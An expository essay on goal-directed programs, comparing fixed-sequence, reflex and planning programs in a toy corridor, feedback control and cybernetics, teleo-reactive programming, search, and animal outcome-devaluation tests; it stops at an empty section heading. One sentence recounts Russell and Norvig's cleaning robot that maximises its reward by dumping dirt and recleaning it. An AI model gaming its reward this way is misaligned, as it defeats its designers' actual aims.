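# What It Means for a Program to Pursue a Goal from Sensor Data

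## Programs, sensors, actions and goals

A goal-pursuing program takes in data about its surroundings and chooses actions that achieve or maintain a particular result. This description fits both a few lines of code that steer a toy car towards a light and the software of an automated taxi. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control engineering and philosophy disagree about what a program must do to count as pursuing a goal. Some would readily say the toy car has a goal, while others think people only talk as if it had one. The toy car pursues one goal in one kind of setting, while the taxi has to reach any address a passenger names, and it is not obvious what the taxi's software needs that the toy car's lacks.

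### The loop, and three programs that run it

Here, a program is a rule that a machine runs to turn the inputs received so far into the next action. The program's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and its sensors measure. A sensor provides some data about the environment, called the sensor input. The program selects an action, the machine carries it out, the environment changes, and the next sensor input reflects the change.

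Suppose, for example, that a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A lamp stands somewhere in the corridor, and the robot's only sensor gives one of three readings: the lamp is to the left, to the right, or here. A side passage of three more cells leaves the corridor at cell 2, runs alongside cell 3 and rejoins at cell 4. The robot can step left, right, up or down, or stay where it is.

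The fixed-sequence program ignores the sensor, steps right four times and stops. The reflex program has three rules: step right if the lamp is to the right, step left if it is to the left, and stay if it is in the current cell. The planning program has a map of all eight cells and the openings between them, and it takes a goal, such as "be at the lamp", as input. The map is a small world model, meaning information that can be used to predict how the environment will respond to each action. The program searches the map for the shortest route to a cell that satisfies the goal, takes one step, and searches again. It keeps track of which cell it is in by counting its moves. When the goal concerns the lamp, it uses the current sensor reading to work out which cells the lamp could be in and heads for the nearest one.

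When the lamp is in cell 5, all three programs step right four times and stop, so an observer could not tell them apart. They differ in what they would have done with other inputs. A program's policy is the full mapping from every possible history of inputs to an action. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a standard artificial intelligence textbook, calls this the agent function and treats it as an abstract mathematical object, with the program as one concrete way of computing it. One could write a policy out as a table with an entry for each history. In the corridor, up to five readings of three kinds give 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible histories, so the table would need 363 entries, while the reflex program has only three rules.

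Different policies can produce the same behaviour on one occasion, as with the fixed-sequence and reflex programs. Two programs can also follow the same policy. If the corridor is clear and the goal is "be at the lamp", the planning program and the reflex program choose the same action after every history the corridor can produce, even though the planning program searches a map and the reflex program has none.

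### What form a goal can take

A goal is a condition on what happens in the environment that actions can make true or keep true. The simplest kind is a state to reach. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define such a goal as a set of states that count as success and a time horizon within which the robot must enter one of them. "Be in cell 5 within six steps" has this form, and several such goals can be combined in sequence, as in "visit cell 2, then cell 5".

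Other goals are conditions to maintain. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) write both kinds of goal in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For a condition φ, ◇φ means that φ holds eventually, and □φ means that it always holds. A weaker form of maintenance, □(¬φ → ◇φ), allows φ to fail as long as the program always restores it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive version refuels after the level has dropped too low, and a proactive version acts beforehand to prevent the drop.

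Whether a program has succeeded can depend on the form of its goal. In the run with the lamp in cell 5, all three programs pass through cell 2, so they satisfy "eventually be in cell 2", but none satisfies "reach cell 2 and stay there". Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also recognise goals that consist only of performing actions. If "step right four times" counted as a goal, the fixed-sequence program would succeed wherever the robot ended up, which is a good reason for tying goals to the environment.

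A goal can also be a score to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where programs improve by trial and error, researchers attach a number called a reward to each experience and look for the policy with the largest expected total. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds its definition of a goal on the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising such a total. A score can rank a quick route above a slow one, which a plain condition cannot do. But it can also reward behaviour that its designer did not want. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning robot that earns credit for the amount of dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it again.

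Rewards are also limited in what they can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a theorem about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience. In any finite environment of the standard kind, one can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones in such a way that no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher total than every unacceptable one.

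For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and sounds a high or a low tone in each. We accept the two policies that use the same tone in both rooms and reject the two that use different tones. A policy's total reward is the reward for its tone in the first room plus the reward for its tone in the second. The two accepted policies together use each tone once in each room, and so do the two rejected ones, so both pairs have the same combined total. Therefore, no choice of rewards can give both accepted policies higher totals than both rejected ones.

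### Specified goals and attributed goals

A specified goal is one that someone has written down or given to the program. An attributed goal is one that an observer assigns to a program to explain or predict what it does.

Specified goals can be static or dynamic. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, call a goal static if the designer built the program so that its behaviour would make some statement true. They regard such a goal as a specification and consider it "somewhat superfluous" to attribute it to the program. A dynamic goal can change while the program runs. In their notation, a program without dynamic goals computes an action f(i) from its information i, and one with them computes f′(g, i), where g is the current goal. "Reach the lamp" is a static goal of the reflex program, since it appears in the designer's notes but not in the three rules.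 The planning program takes g as an input.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that if a program works out its goal g from its information i and its built-in static goals, then some function f(i) with no separate goal produces the same actions. The separate goal makes the designer's job easier, but an outside observer might never detect it.

Observers have to infer goals from behaviour, and behaviour usually fits several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to reach the cheese" predicts its moves well. A single run in the corridor supports "reach the lamp", "reach cell 5" and "reach the right-hand wall" equally. Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals and, as Abel and Ho explain, deal with it by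 changing the animal's surroundings. For example, they move the water in a maze and see whether a rat keeps running to the old place, out of habit, or stops.

### Three tests in the corridor

We can vary the corridor example in the same way. In the first test, the lamp moves to cell 3. In the second, the lamp is back in cell 5, but a crate fills cell 3 and only the side passage is open. In the third, the corridor is clear, the lamp stays in cell 5, and the goal becomes "be in cell 2". A program passes if the robot reaches the right cell and stays there.

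| Program | Lamp in cell 3 | Crate in cell 3 | New goal: cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence | Ends in cell 5: fails | Ends in cell 2: fails | Ends in cell 5: fails |
| Reflex | Ends in cell 3: passes | Stuck in cell 2: fails | Ends in cell 5: fails |
| Planning | Ends in cell 3: passes | Ends in cell 5 after six steps: passes | Ends in cell 2: passes |

The fixed-sequence program fails the first test because nothing the sensor registers can alter its actions. Animals have routines like this. Russell and Norvig cite the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the plugging movements without it.

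With the crate in place, the reflex program keeps reading "right" in cell 2 and pushing against the crate. Getting to the lamp now requires a step up, which no rule provides. Russell and Norvig note that such loops are often unavoidable for programs that act only on the current input, and that random actions offer a way out. A reflex program that took an occasional random step would eventually get through the side passage. The planning program can find that route without random steps, but only if its map is correct. If nobody has marked the crate on the map, it also gets stuck pushing against the crate in cell 2.

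Unlike the earlier tests, the third cannot be run on two of the programs, because they have no input for a goal. To send the reflex program to cell 2, someone must either move the lamp there or rewrite the program's rules.

The planning program can both accept a goal as input and search for a way to reach it, but these are separate abilities, and a program can have the first without the second. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, gives a three-rule program called *goto(loc)*, in which *loc* can be any location: if the robot is there, do nothing; if it is facing that way, move; otherwise, turn. Another three-rule program, *amble(loc)*, gets around obstacles by heading first for a point to one side when something blocks the straight path. Although Nilsson assumes a perceptual system that computes this point, so that much of the computation happens outside the rules,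 neither program searches through possible routes.

The tests may also make planning look safer than it is, because they assume that every selected action succeeds. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) observe that planning has a simple formal definition, as a mapping from problems to plans, but that acting is much harder to formalise. Suppose the lamp is in cell 5, the way is clear, and the wheels slip on the second step right, leaving the robot in cell 2. The fixed-sequence program issues its two remaining commands and stops in cell 4. The reflex program reads "right", steps again and reaches the lamp one step late. The planning program counts the failed move, so when the robot is in cell 4, the program's count is 5. The sensor still reads "right", but the map has no cell further right to search for, so the robot stops one cell short. A position sensor would fix this, but only because the program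 searches again after each step. The National University of Singapore lecture notes *Problem-solving agents* raise the problem for a simpler planner, which searches once and is then in effect a fixed-sequence program while it works through its stored list of actions.

### Two things called trivial

People who dismiss a program's goal as trivial sometimes mean that the attributed goal would fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing. This is a trivial goal attribution. If there is no lamp in the corridor, for example, every possible walk is compatible with the claim that the program is looking for the lamp. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point with a maze that contains no cheese, where random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuit. Russell and Norvig mention that a pocket calculator could be described as choosing to display 4 after someone types "2 + 2 =", though this description hardly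 helps anyone understand the calculator. Whether every program has a goal in this trivial sense is a separate question.

People also use "trivial" for a program that really pursues one goal by one fixed rule, as the reflex program does and, on the usual account, a thermostat does. Such programs are easy to write, but attributing a goal to them still makes a prediction that could be false. If we say the robot goes to the lamp, we predict that it will stop in cell 3 when the lamp is there. This prediction is true of the reflex program and false of the fixed-sequence program.

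Neither amounts to general goal pursuit, which is one program succeeding at many different goals, over many steps and in varied conditions. The planning program has a little of this generality, with eight possible destinations in one small building. The taxi needs much more. It must find its way through unfamiliar traffic, and Russell and Norvig list among its aims a trip that is safe, fast, legal and profitable, which will sometimes conflict. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree called goal complexity, which depends on how far a goal breaks down into subgoals, how long a plan it requires, how many criteria must be met at once and under what constraints.

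Whether the corridor programs pursue goals depends on which of four views one takes. The first is that a program pursues a goal when it acts to correct the difference between how things are and how they should be, which the reflex program does but the fixed-sequence program does not. The second is that the program must itself hold the goal and work out how to reach it, which only the planning program does. The third is that a program has whatever goal best predicts its behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside it. The fourth is that the goals belong to the people who make or use the program, so the robot in the corridor has none of its own.

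## The view that pursuing a goal is correcting error by feedback

On the first view, pursuing a goal is what engineers call negative feedback, in which a sensor measures how far things are from a target and the measurement determines an action that shrinks the gap. This definition doesn't require thought, desire or a written goal, so it covers thermostats, guided torpedoes and the three-rule reflex program, along with much of what animals do. Many people find this breadth attractive, but it also leads to most of the objections.

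### Behaviour that its own error controls

The classic statement of the view dates from the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to a short paper central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

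*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers an object's inputs and outputs but not its internal structure. It calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, which excludes the motion of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is controlled, as it proceeds, by the remaining error between the object's state and that final condition.

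Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the idea that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it keeps changing its course in response to signals from the target. They compare this with a person lifting a glass of water, who chooses the result and not a sequence of muscle contractions.

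Some purposeful behaviour uses no signals from the goal once it has started. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for nerve impulses from the eye to reach the muscles in time to alter it. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, since they require signals from the goal only "at some time". A planning program that searches only once is similar, because it does not revise its plan after the search.

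Feedback can also make an error grow. Suppose that at each step a machine corrects its course by k times its current error e, so that the next error is (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. With k = 1.5, the machine overshoots, but by less each time. With k = 2.5, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and the machine swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of oscillation in a light-seeking machine and compare it with the movements of patients whose cerebellum is damaged. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand shakes more and more until the water spills.

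Feedback can be combined with prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee both the stone's path and the target's. The stone's path results from the thrower's own action, so predicting it already requires a small world model. The feedback view therefore does not limit goal pursuit to programs that react only to the current input.

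### A thermostat and a timer

Suppose that a room loses 10% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures at each step, and that a heater adds 2 degrees in each step that it runs. If the temperature is T indoors and U outdoors, the next indoor temperature is

T′ = T − 0.1(T − U) + 2h,

where h is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. If the heater runs for a fraction d of the time, the average temperature settles where the losses equal the gains. This gives 0.1(T − U) = 2d, or T = U + 20d.

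A timer runs the heater for three steps in every four, so d = 0.75. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room averages 5 + 15 = 20 degrees and stays within a degree of that. A thermostat runs the heater whenever the indoor reading is below 20. In the same weather, it keeps the room between 18.5 and 20.5 degrees. The two rooms stay at similar temperatures until the weather changes.

| Outdoor temperature | Average indoors with timer | Average indoors with thermostat |
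|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 19.5 |
| 2 | 17 | about 19.3 |
| −5 | 10 | 15 |

The thermostat has no outdoor sensor. But when it is 2 degrees outside, the room cools faster, so the reading is below 20 more often and the heater runs about 86% of the time instead of 73%. The room with the timer gets 3 degrees colder.

At −5 degrees outside, a heater that never switches off can only keep the room at −5 + 20 = 15 degrees. The thermostat runs the heater continuously and still falls short of the target, while the timer still switches it off for one step in four. A program can therefore pursue a goal it cannot reach. In the mild weather, the timer's average is closer to 20 than the thermostat's. Someone who knew the weather in advance could do very well without feedback. Feedback is useful mainly for conditions that nobody foresaw.

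The target can be a range rather than a single number. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, with a range of about 35 to 40 degrees. The target may also move. A heat-seeking missile following an aircraft, for example, corrects its error by constantly changing course.

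### Reaching one end by several routes

Philosophers have tried to characterize goal pursuit with two criteria an observer can check. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It calls a system persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, to stay on course for the outcome.

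The reflex program in the corridor is plastic, since it reaches the lamp from any cell when the way is clear. It is persistent when the lamp moves or the wheels slip, but not when a crate blocks the corridor. Since persistence holds only for some range of disturbances, a program can have more or less of it.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates the criteria with the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats. A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria, though hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push.

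The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended the two criteria, tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent. Bedau tests several readings of this condition. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as pursuing a goal, because gravity and the temperature that stretches the band are independent. If the system must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes that pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the water in the blood. Bedau attributes these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

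The heated room presents the same difficulty. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and an open window has cooled the room to 12. Once the window is shut, the timer's room drifts back to within a degree of 20 in about 20 steps, because the deviation shrinks by 10% per step. The thermostat's room takes 8 steps. Both rooms recover from a range of starting temperatures, even though the timer doesn't respond to temperature.

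The thermostat differs from the marble and the timer in how it brings about the recovery. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This excludes the marble. The timer's heater also does work, but the timer is excluded by the requirement that the error control the action. Rosenblueth and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of teleological behaviour. The marble is therefore a weak objection to the feedback view of programs, because one can check whether a program's sensor input changes what it does.

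### Compiling goals into a circuit

The thermostat has one target and one device to switch on and off. Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988) shows how to turn richer goals into code that reacts just as directly. Her programming language, Gapps, is for robots that must respond quickly in places where they cannot predict the effects of every action. Searching for a plan can take too long in these conditions, so Gapps translates the goals into code before the robot starts moving.

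In Gapps, ach(p) is the goal of achieving a condition p, maint(p) the goal of maintaining it, and do(a) the goal of performing an action a. Programmers can combine goals with "and", "or" and "not". They also write reduction rules, which replace a goal G with a more specific goal G′ such that any action leading to G′ also leads to G. A rule for the corridor robot might look like this:

```
ach(at lamp) reduces to:
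    if the lamp is to the right:       do(step right)
    else if the lamp is to the left:   do(step left)
    else:                              do(stay)
```

The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into something a machine can run, applies such rules until only conditions and actions remain. In this case it produces the three rules of the reflex program. It then turns them into a digital circuit that outputs the action for the first true condition. The circuit has a fixed size, so its response time has a fixed limit. On a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International, programs of this kind updated their internal state many times per second.

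When a program combines goals, as in "have the hammer and have the saw", the compiler looks for actions that suit both parts. If the hammer is in a room to the left and the saw in a room to the right, there may be no such action, and the circuit outputs an error. The programmer therefore adds a reduction rule for the pair. If the robot has one tool, it keeps that tool and goes for the other. If it has neither, it goes for the closer one. Once it starts towards the hammer, the hammer stays closer than the saw, so the robot won't turn back halfway.

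Kaelbling also ranks goals by priority. In one example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order. It pushes the block silently for as long as it can. If the block is in a corner, where the robot cannot get behind it without hitting a wall, the robot asks a person to move it. All the symbolic work on goals took place during compilation, so the robot does not deliberate as it runs. The running circuit tests conditions and outputs actions, and it contains no statement of the goal.

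The robot can still take orders if the programmer gives it a standing goal of following them and a rule for each kind of command. The destination in a command to move is then an input. A Gapps program can also use a planner. If a plan for reaching a room in time is ready, the robot takes the plan's first step. If not, the robot drives in the room's general direction when time is short and otherwise waits for the plan.

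Kaelbling proves that the actions in a compiled program lead to its goal, but for an ach goal this means only that each action is consistent with the goal's eventually coming true. She would have preferred to require progress, but found no good way to define it for every setting. A robot that paced up and down the corridor forever would meet the weaker standard, since it could still reach the lamp after any step. The compiler therefore doesn't guarantee that a program's rules reduce the error, and the programmer has to write rules that do.

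### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson's teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action. The robot performs the action for the first true condition and switches as soon as a different condition becomes the first true one. The top condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. The programmer works backwards from the goal so that each other action normally brings about a condition higher on the list, which Nilsson calls the regression property. A list is complete if at least one condition is true in every situation. A list with both properties is universal, and it always achieves its goal if the sensors and actions work correctly.

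For example, suppose that the lamp is in cell 5 and the crate is in cell 3. The robot has extra sensors that report where it is and whether the corridor is clear all the way to a lamp on its right. This program gets it to the lamp:

```
at the lamp                         →  do nothing
corridor clear to lamp on right     →  step right
side passage, above cell 4          →  step down
anywhere else in side passage       →  step right
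in cell 2                           →  step up
otherwise                           →  step right
```

The last rule takes the robot from cell 1 to cell 2, where it steps up into the side passage. It then steps right twice, comes down into cell 4 and steps right to the lamp. This takes six steps, the same number as the planning program takes. If someone carries the robot back to cell 1, the rules take it along the same route again. If someone removes the crate while the robot is in cell 2, the second condition becomes true and the robot goes straight along the corridor.

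The program therefore passes the crate test without a map or a search. But the programmer had to find the detour before writing the rules, and the rules work only for this arrangement. If the robot starts in cell 5 and the lamp is in cell 1, the last rule makes it push against the right-hand wall forever.

Nilsson imagines building the circuitry while the program runs, creating the circuits for a subprogram only when the robot needs them. This keeps the circuitry smaller than if it had to cover every contingency in advance. Clark and Robinson's *Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR* describes a later extension of the language in which conditions can be queries to a store of changing facts, so a rule can depend on more than the current sensor reading.

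### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticises the basic definitions in the 1943 account. The account defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor points out that a perfectly static object then "behaves" if the things around it move. He also notes that the account never defines "correlation", and he takes the term to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If so, a clockwork toy that runs into a wall and stops there has reached a definite correlation with the wall. These points count against the broad definition of purposeful behaviour, but much less against the narrower idea of behaviour controlled by its own error, because nothing about the wall guided the toy.

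Taylor also argued that it is hard to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose a desk lamp warms a thermostat's sensor, so that it reads 3 degrees too high. The feedback then keeps the reading near 20 degrees and the room near 17, although the homeowner wanted the room at 20.

A defender of the feedback view can reply that the goal is whatever the feedback holds steady, and that experiments can reveal it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant, although they probably benefit from something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The reply works for the thermostat too, but it means the goal attributed to a program may not be the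 one its designer specified.

Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted this. Tugby cites a remark in their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. They also observed that Taylor objected to almost everything in their original paper, and complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor conceded that the complaint was fair but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms.

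Goals whose object is missing are harder to explain on this view, because feedback requires signals from the goal and a missing object sends none. Okasha gives the example of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up, and considers this enough to refute a definition in terms of feedback alone. Tugby discusses a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. There is no mouse to send signals, and the crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse.

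The usual response is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it. This works well for programs, because they are easy to run again. If the robot is wandering in a corridor without a lamp, we can add a lamp and see whether the robot goes to it.

It works less well for a program that always fails. The machine with k = 2.5 overshoots by more each time, wherever the target is. We could say that it would hit the target if its corrections were smaller, but that would be a different machine. If we may redesign a machine at will, almost anything can count as pursuing almost any goal. Tugby finds more generally that the most obvious definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become empty.

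One can still tell what the machine is aiming at from how it uses its error signal, since every correction is towards the target but too large. But this means looking at the mechanism, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to avoid. Okasha thinks it better to stop defining goals by behaviour and appeal directly to what is inside, such as a state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Taylor answered the complaint about his own view in a similar way, by explaining purpose in terms of belief and desire.

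## The view that a program must hold the goal and work out how to reach it

Taylor's explanation of purpose by belief and desire fits the planning program fairly well. The program's map functions as a belief about the corridor, and its input goal functions as a desire. People who hold this view think that a program pursues a goal only if it has both and uses them together to choose its actions.

One way to state the view starts with a model case, in which a program explicitly represents some way the world could be. It generates a range of plans, predicts what each would lead to, compares the predictions with the represented outcome and carries out the plan whose prediction matches best. Other systems pursue goals to the extent that they resemble this program in relevant ways. The thermostat's setting of 20 degrees might count as a represented outcome, but the thermostat makes no predictions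 and has no alternative plans to compare.

The view easily explains the cases of the dried-up stream and the empty mousehole, because an animal can represent a stream or a mouse that isn't there, just as the planning program can have the goal "be at the lamp" in a corridor without a lamp.

### Goal-based agents

Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "goal-based agent" for a program that holds a goal and works out how to reach it. Their example is an automated taxi at a junction, where it can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Even a complete description of the traffic would not determine the correct choice, because that depends on where the passenger wants to go. The program therefore needs information about which situations are desirable as well as what its actions would bring about.

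They also describe a reflex agent with internal state, which already has some information of the second kind. For example, it can work out that an overtaking car is probably closer than it was a moment ago, even when no camera is pointing that way. But it uses this information only to keep track of the present, while the goal-based agent uses it to look ahead. On this view, a world model isn't enough for goal pursuit, because a program might have one and never use it to compare possible futures.

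Suppose the car in front of the taxi brakes. A reflex program brakes in response to the brake lights because its designer worked out beforehand that it should. A goal-based program could infer that it should brake, because the car in front will slow down and only braking will prevent a collision. This takes more computation, but Russell and Norvig consider it far more flexible. If it starts to rain, the goal-based program can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on that estimate changes. Someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex program's rules to get the same result.

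### Searching the corridor

Breadth-first search is one of the simplest ways for a program to work out a route. Call the three cells of the side passage A, B and C, so that A is above cell 2, B is above cell 3 and C is above cell 4. The robot is in cell 1 and the lamp is in cell 5. The program keeps a queue of states to examine, where a state is a cell the robot could be in:

```
put the starting state in the queue
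repeat:
    take the state s at the front of the queue
    for each action a:
        t = predict(s, a)
        if t has not come up before:
            record that action a led from s to t
            if goal(t): trace the record back to the start and stop
            otherwise: put t at the back of the queue
```

Expanding a state means taking it from the queue and predicting the result of every action there. The table lists the states in the order the program expands them, with the new states each one yields. The program tries the actions in the order left, right, up, down.

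| Expansion | Corridor clear | Crate in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| 2 | 2 → 3, A | 2 → A |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | A → B |
| 4 | A → B | B → C |
| 5 | 4 → 5, goal found | C → 4 |
| 6 | | 4 → 5, goal found |

In the clear corridor, the search explores a little of the side passage before it finds the lamp, then returns the plan of stepping right four times. With the crate marked on the map, the program predicts that stepping right from cell 2 will leave the robot in cell 2, so that action leads to no new cell. The search continues through the side passage and returns the plan right, up, right, right, down, right, without the programmer having to write a rule about detours.

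Since new states go to the back of the queue, the program examines everything one step away before anything two steps away, and so on, so no route is shorter than the first one it finds. But the number of states can grow very quickly. If there are three actions at every step and each sequence of actions leads to a different state, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states 20 steps away.

### Means-ends analysis

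Means-ends analysis narrows a program's search to actions relevant to a difference between the present state and the goal. The introduction to Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture lists it among their basic contributions to artificial intelligence, some of which they made with J. C. Shaw at the RAND Corporation. Their best-known program of this kind, the General Problem Solver, dates from the late 1950s.

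To transform one object into another, the General Problem Solver compares the two and picks a difference. It then looks in a table for an operator, meaning an available action, that affects that kind of difference. If the current object meets the operator's conditions, the program applies the operator. If not, it sets a subgoal of transforming the current object into one that does, and repeats the procedure on that subgoal.

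*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on a teaching site, reproduces a run in which the program works on logical formulas. Towards the end, the program has "(P or Q) and R", and the target is "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ and applies a rule that reverses the order of P and Q. It then compares the result with the target, finds them identical and stops.

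The same method gets the robot past the crate. Suppose the table pairs "too far left" with stepping right, and "blocked on the right" with stepping up or down. From cell 1, the program plans a step right to cell 2. The robot would still be too far left there, but the crate would block another step right. The program therefore sets a subgoal of reaching a state where the way right is clear, and plans a step up to A to achieve it. Two steps right lead to C, where the passage ends and the way right is blocked again. A step down and a step right complete the plan.

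The order in which the program deals with differences matters. In B the robot would be both too far left and in the wrong row. If the program dealt with the row first, it would look for the nearest way down. The openings at A and C are equally near, but the one at A leads back to cell 2. Means-ends analysis can therefore go round in circles, whereas breadth-first search always finds a route on a finite map if there is one.

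Both programs depend on information that someone has to supply:

| | Breadth-first search in the corridor | General Problem Solver on formulas |
|---|---|---|
| States | The eight cells | Formulas |
| Actions | Steps left, right, up and down | Rules for rewriting formulas |
| Predicted effects | The cell that each step leads to | The formula that each rule produces |
| Goal test | Is the lamp in this cell? | Is this formula the same as the target? |
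| Further guidance | None | Kinds of difference, and the rules that affect each kind |

"Working out how to reach the goal" therefore means only that the program here derives the sequence of actions itself, from facts that people gave it.

The view would assume what it should explain if only a mind could consider plans. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) claimed to show in detail how a mechanism could do it by combining elementary operations. Their theory of human problem solving took the form of a program that searched for possible solutions, generated them from simpler elements and evaluated partial ones. In the corridor, considering a plan amounts to looking up cells on a map and adding them to a list.

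### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists can't inspect an animal's code, so they test for the same distinction through behaviour. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, describes two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 for calling a behaviour goal-directed. The animal must show evidence that it knows how the behaviour relates to its outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants that outcome (the desire criterion). The usual test is outcome devaluation. Experimenters train an animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward less attractive and see whether the animal still performs the action.

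*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a modern version. Rats had learned to press two levers for two different rewards. The experimenters lowered the value of one reward by letting the rats have their fill of it, then gave them access to both levers, neither of which delivered anything for the first five minutes. The rats pressed the lever for the devalued reward less than the other one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). The degrees of freedom imply 30 rats in three groups, which received different drug treatments. The treatments did not detectably change this effect (p = 0.19).

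The levers deliver no rewards during this part of the test. If they did, a rat could press, find the devalued food unappealing, and press less from then on, without having known beforehand what the lever would bring. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a session that separates this kind of learning from prior knowledge by running five minutes without rewards, then 25 minutes with them.

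Rats don't always pass this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the experimenters devalued sucrose pellets by injecting one group of rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. These rats came to eat far fewer pellets than rats injected with salt solution. But when pressing produced nothing, both groups pressed a similar amount and still chose the lever that went with the current signal. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. Their evident dislike of the pellets did not affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

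Researchers call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* measures where a rat falls between them with the index (V − D)/(V + D), where V and D are the numbers of presses for the valued and devalued rewards. If a rat presses 30 times for the valued reward and 10 for the devalued one, the index is 20/40 = 0.5. A rat that ignores the devaluation scores about 0.

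To try this in the corridor, suppose the robot goes to the lamp to charge its battery, and someone fully charges the battery before a run. The fixed-sequence program still steps right four times, and the reflex program still goes to the lamp. The planning program also goes there if its goal input is still "be at the lamp". If someone changes the input to "be in cell 1", the robot stays where it is from the first step, without having to revisit the lamp and discover that charging is useless. The planning program thus has something like the required belief, but a person has to supply the desire. To pass the test unaided, it would need another rule that sets its goal according to the battery level.

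A program can also pass the test without any planning. If we put the rule "if the battery is full, stay" at the top of the reflex program, it stops going to the lamp just as promptly. The test is good evidence that a program works out what to do only if neither a designer nor earlier experience has supplied the answer. Experimenters who work with rats try to rule out other explanations. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, the rats drank sucrose and received their injections away from the lever, so they had no chance to learn directly that pressing led to illness. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, each rat received two rewards but only one was followed by illness, so a general loss of appetite would not produce a difference between the levers.

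### Skilled action without search

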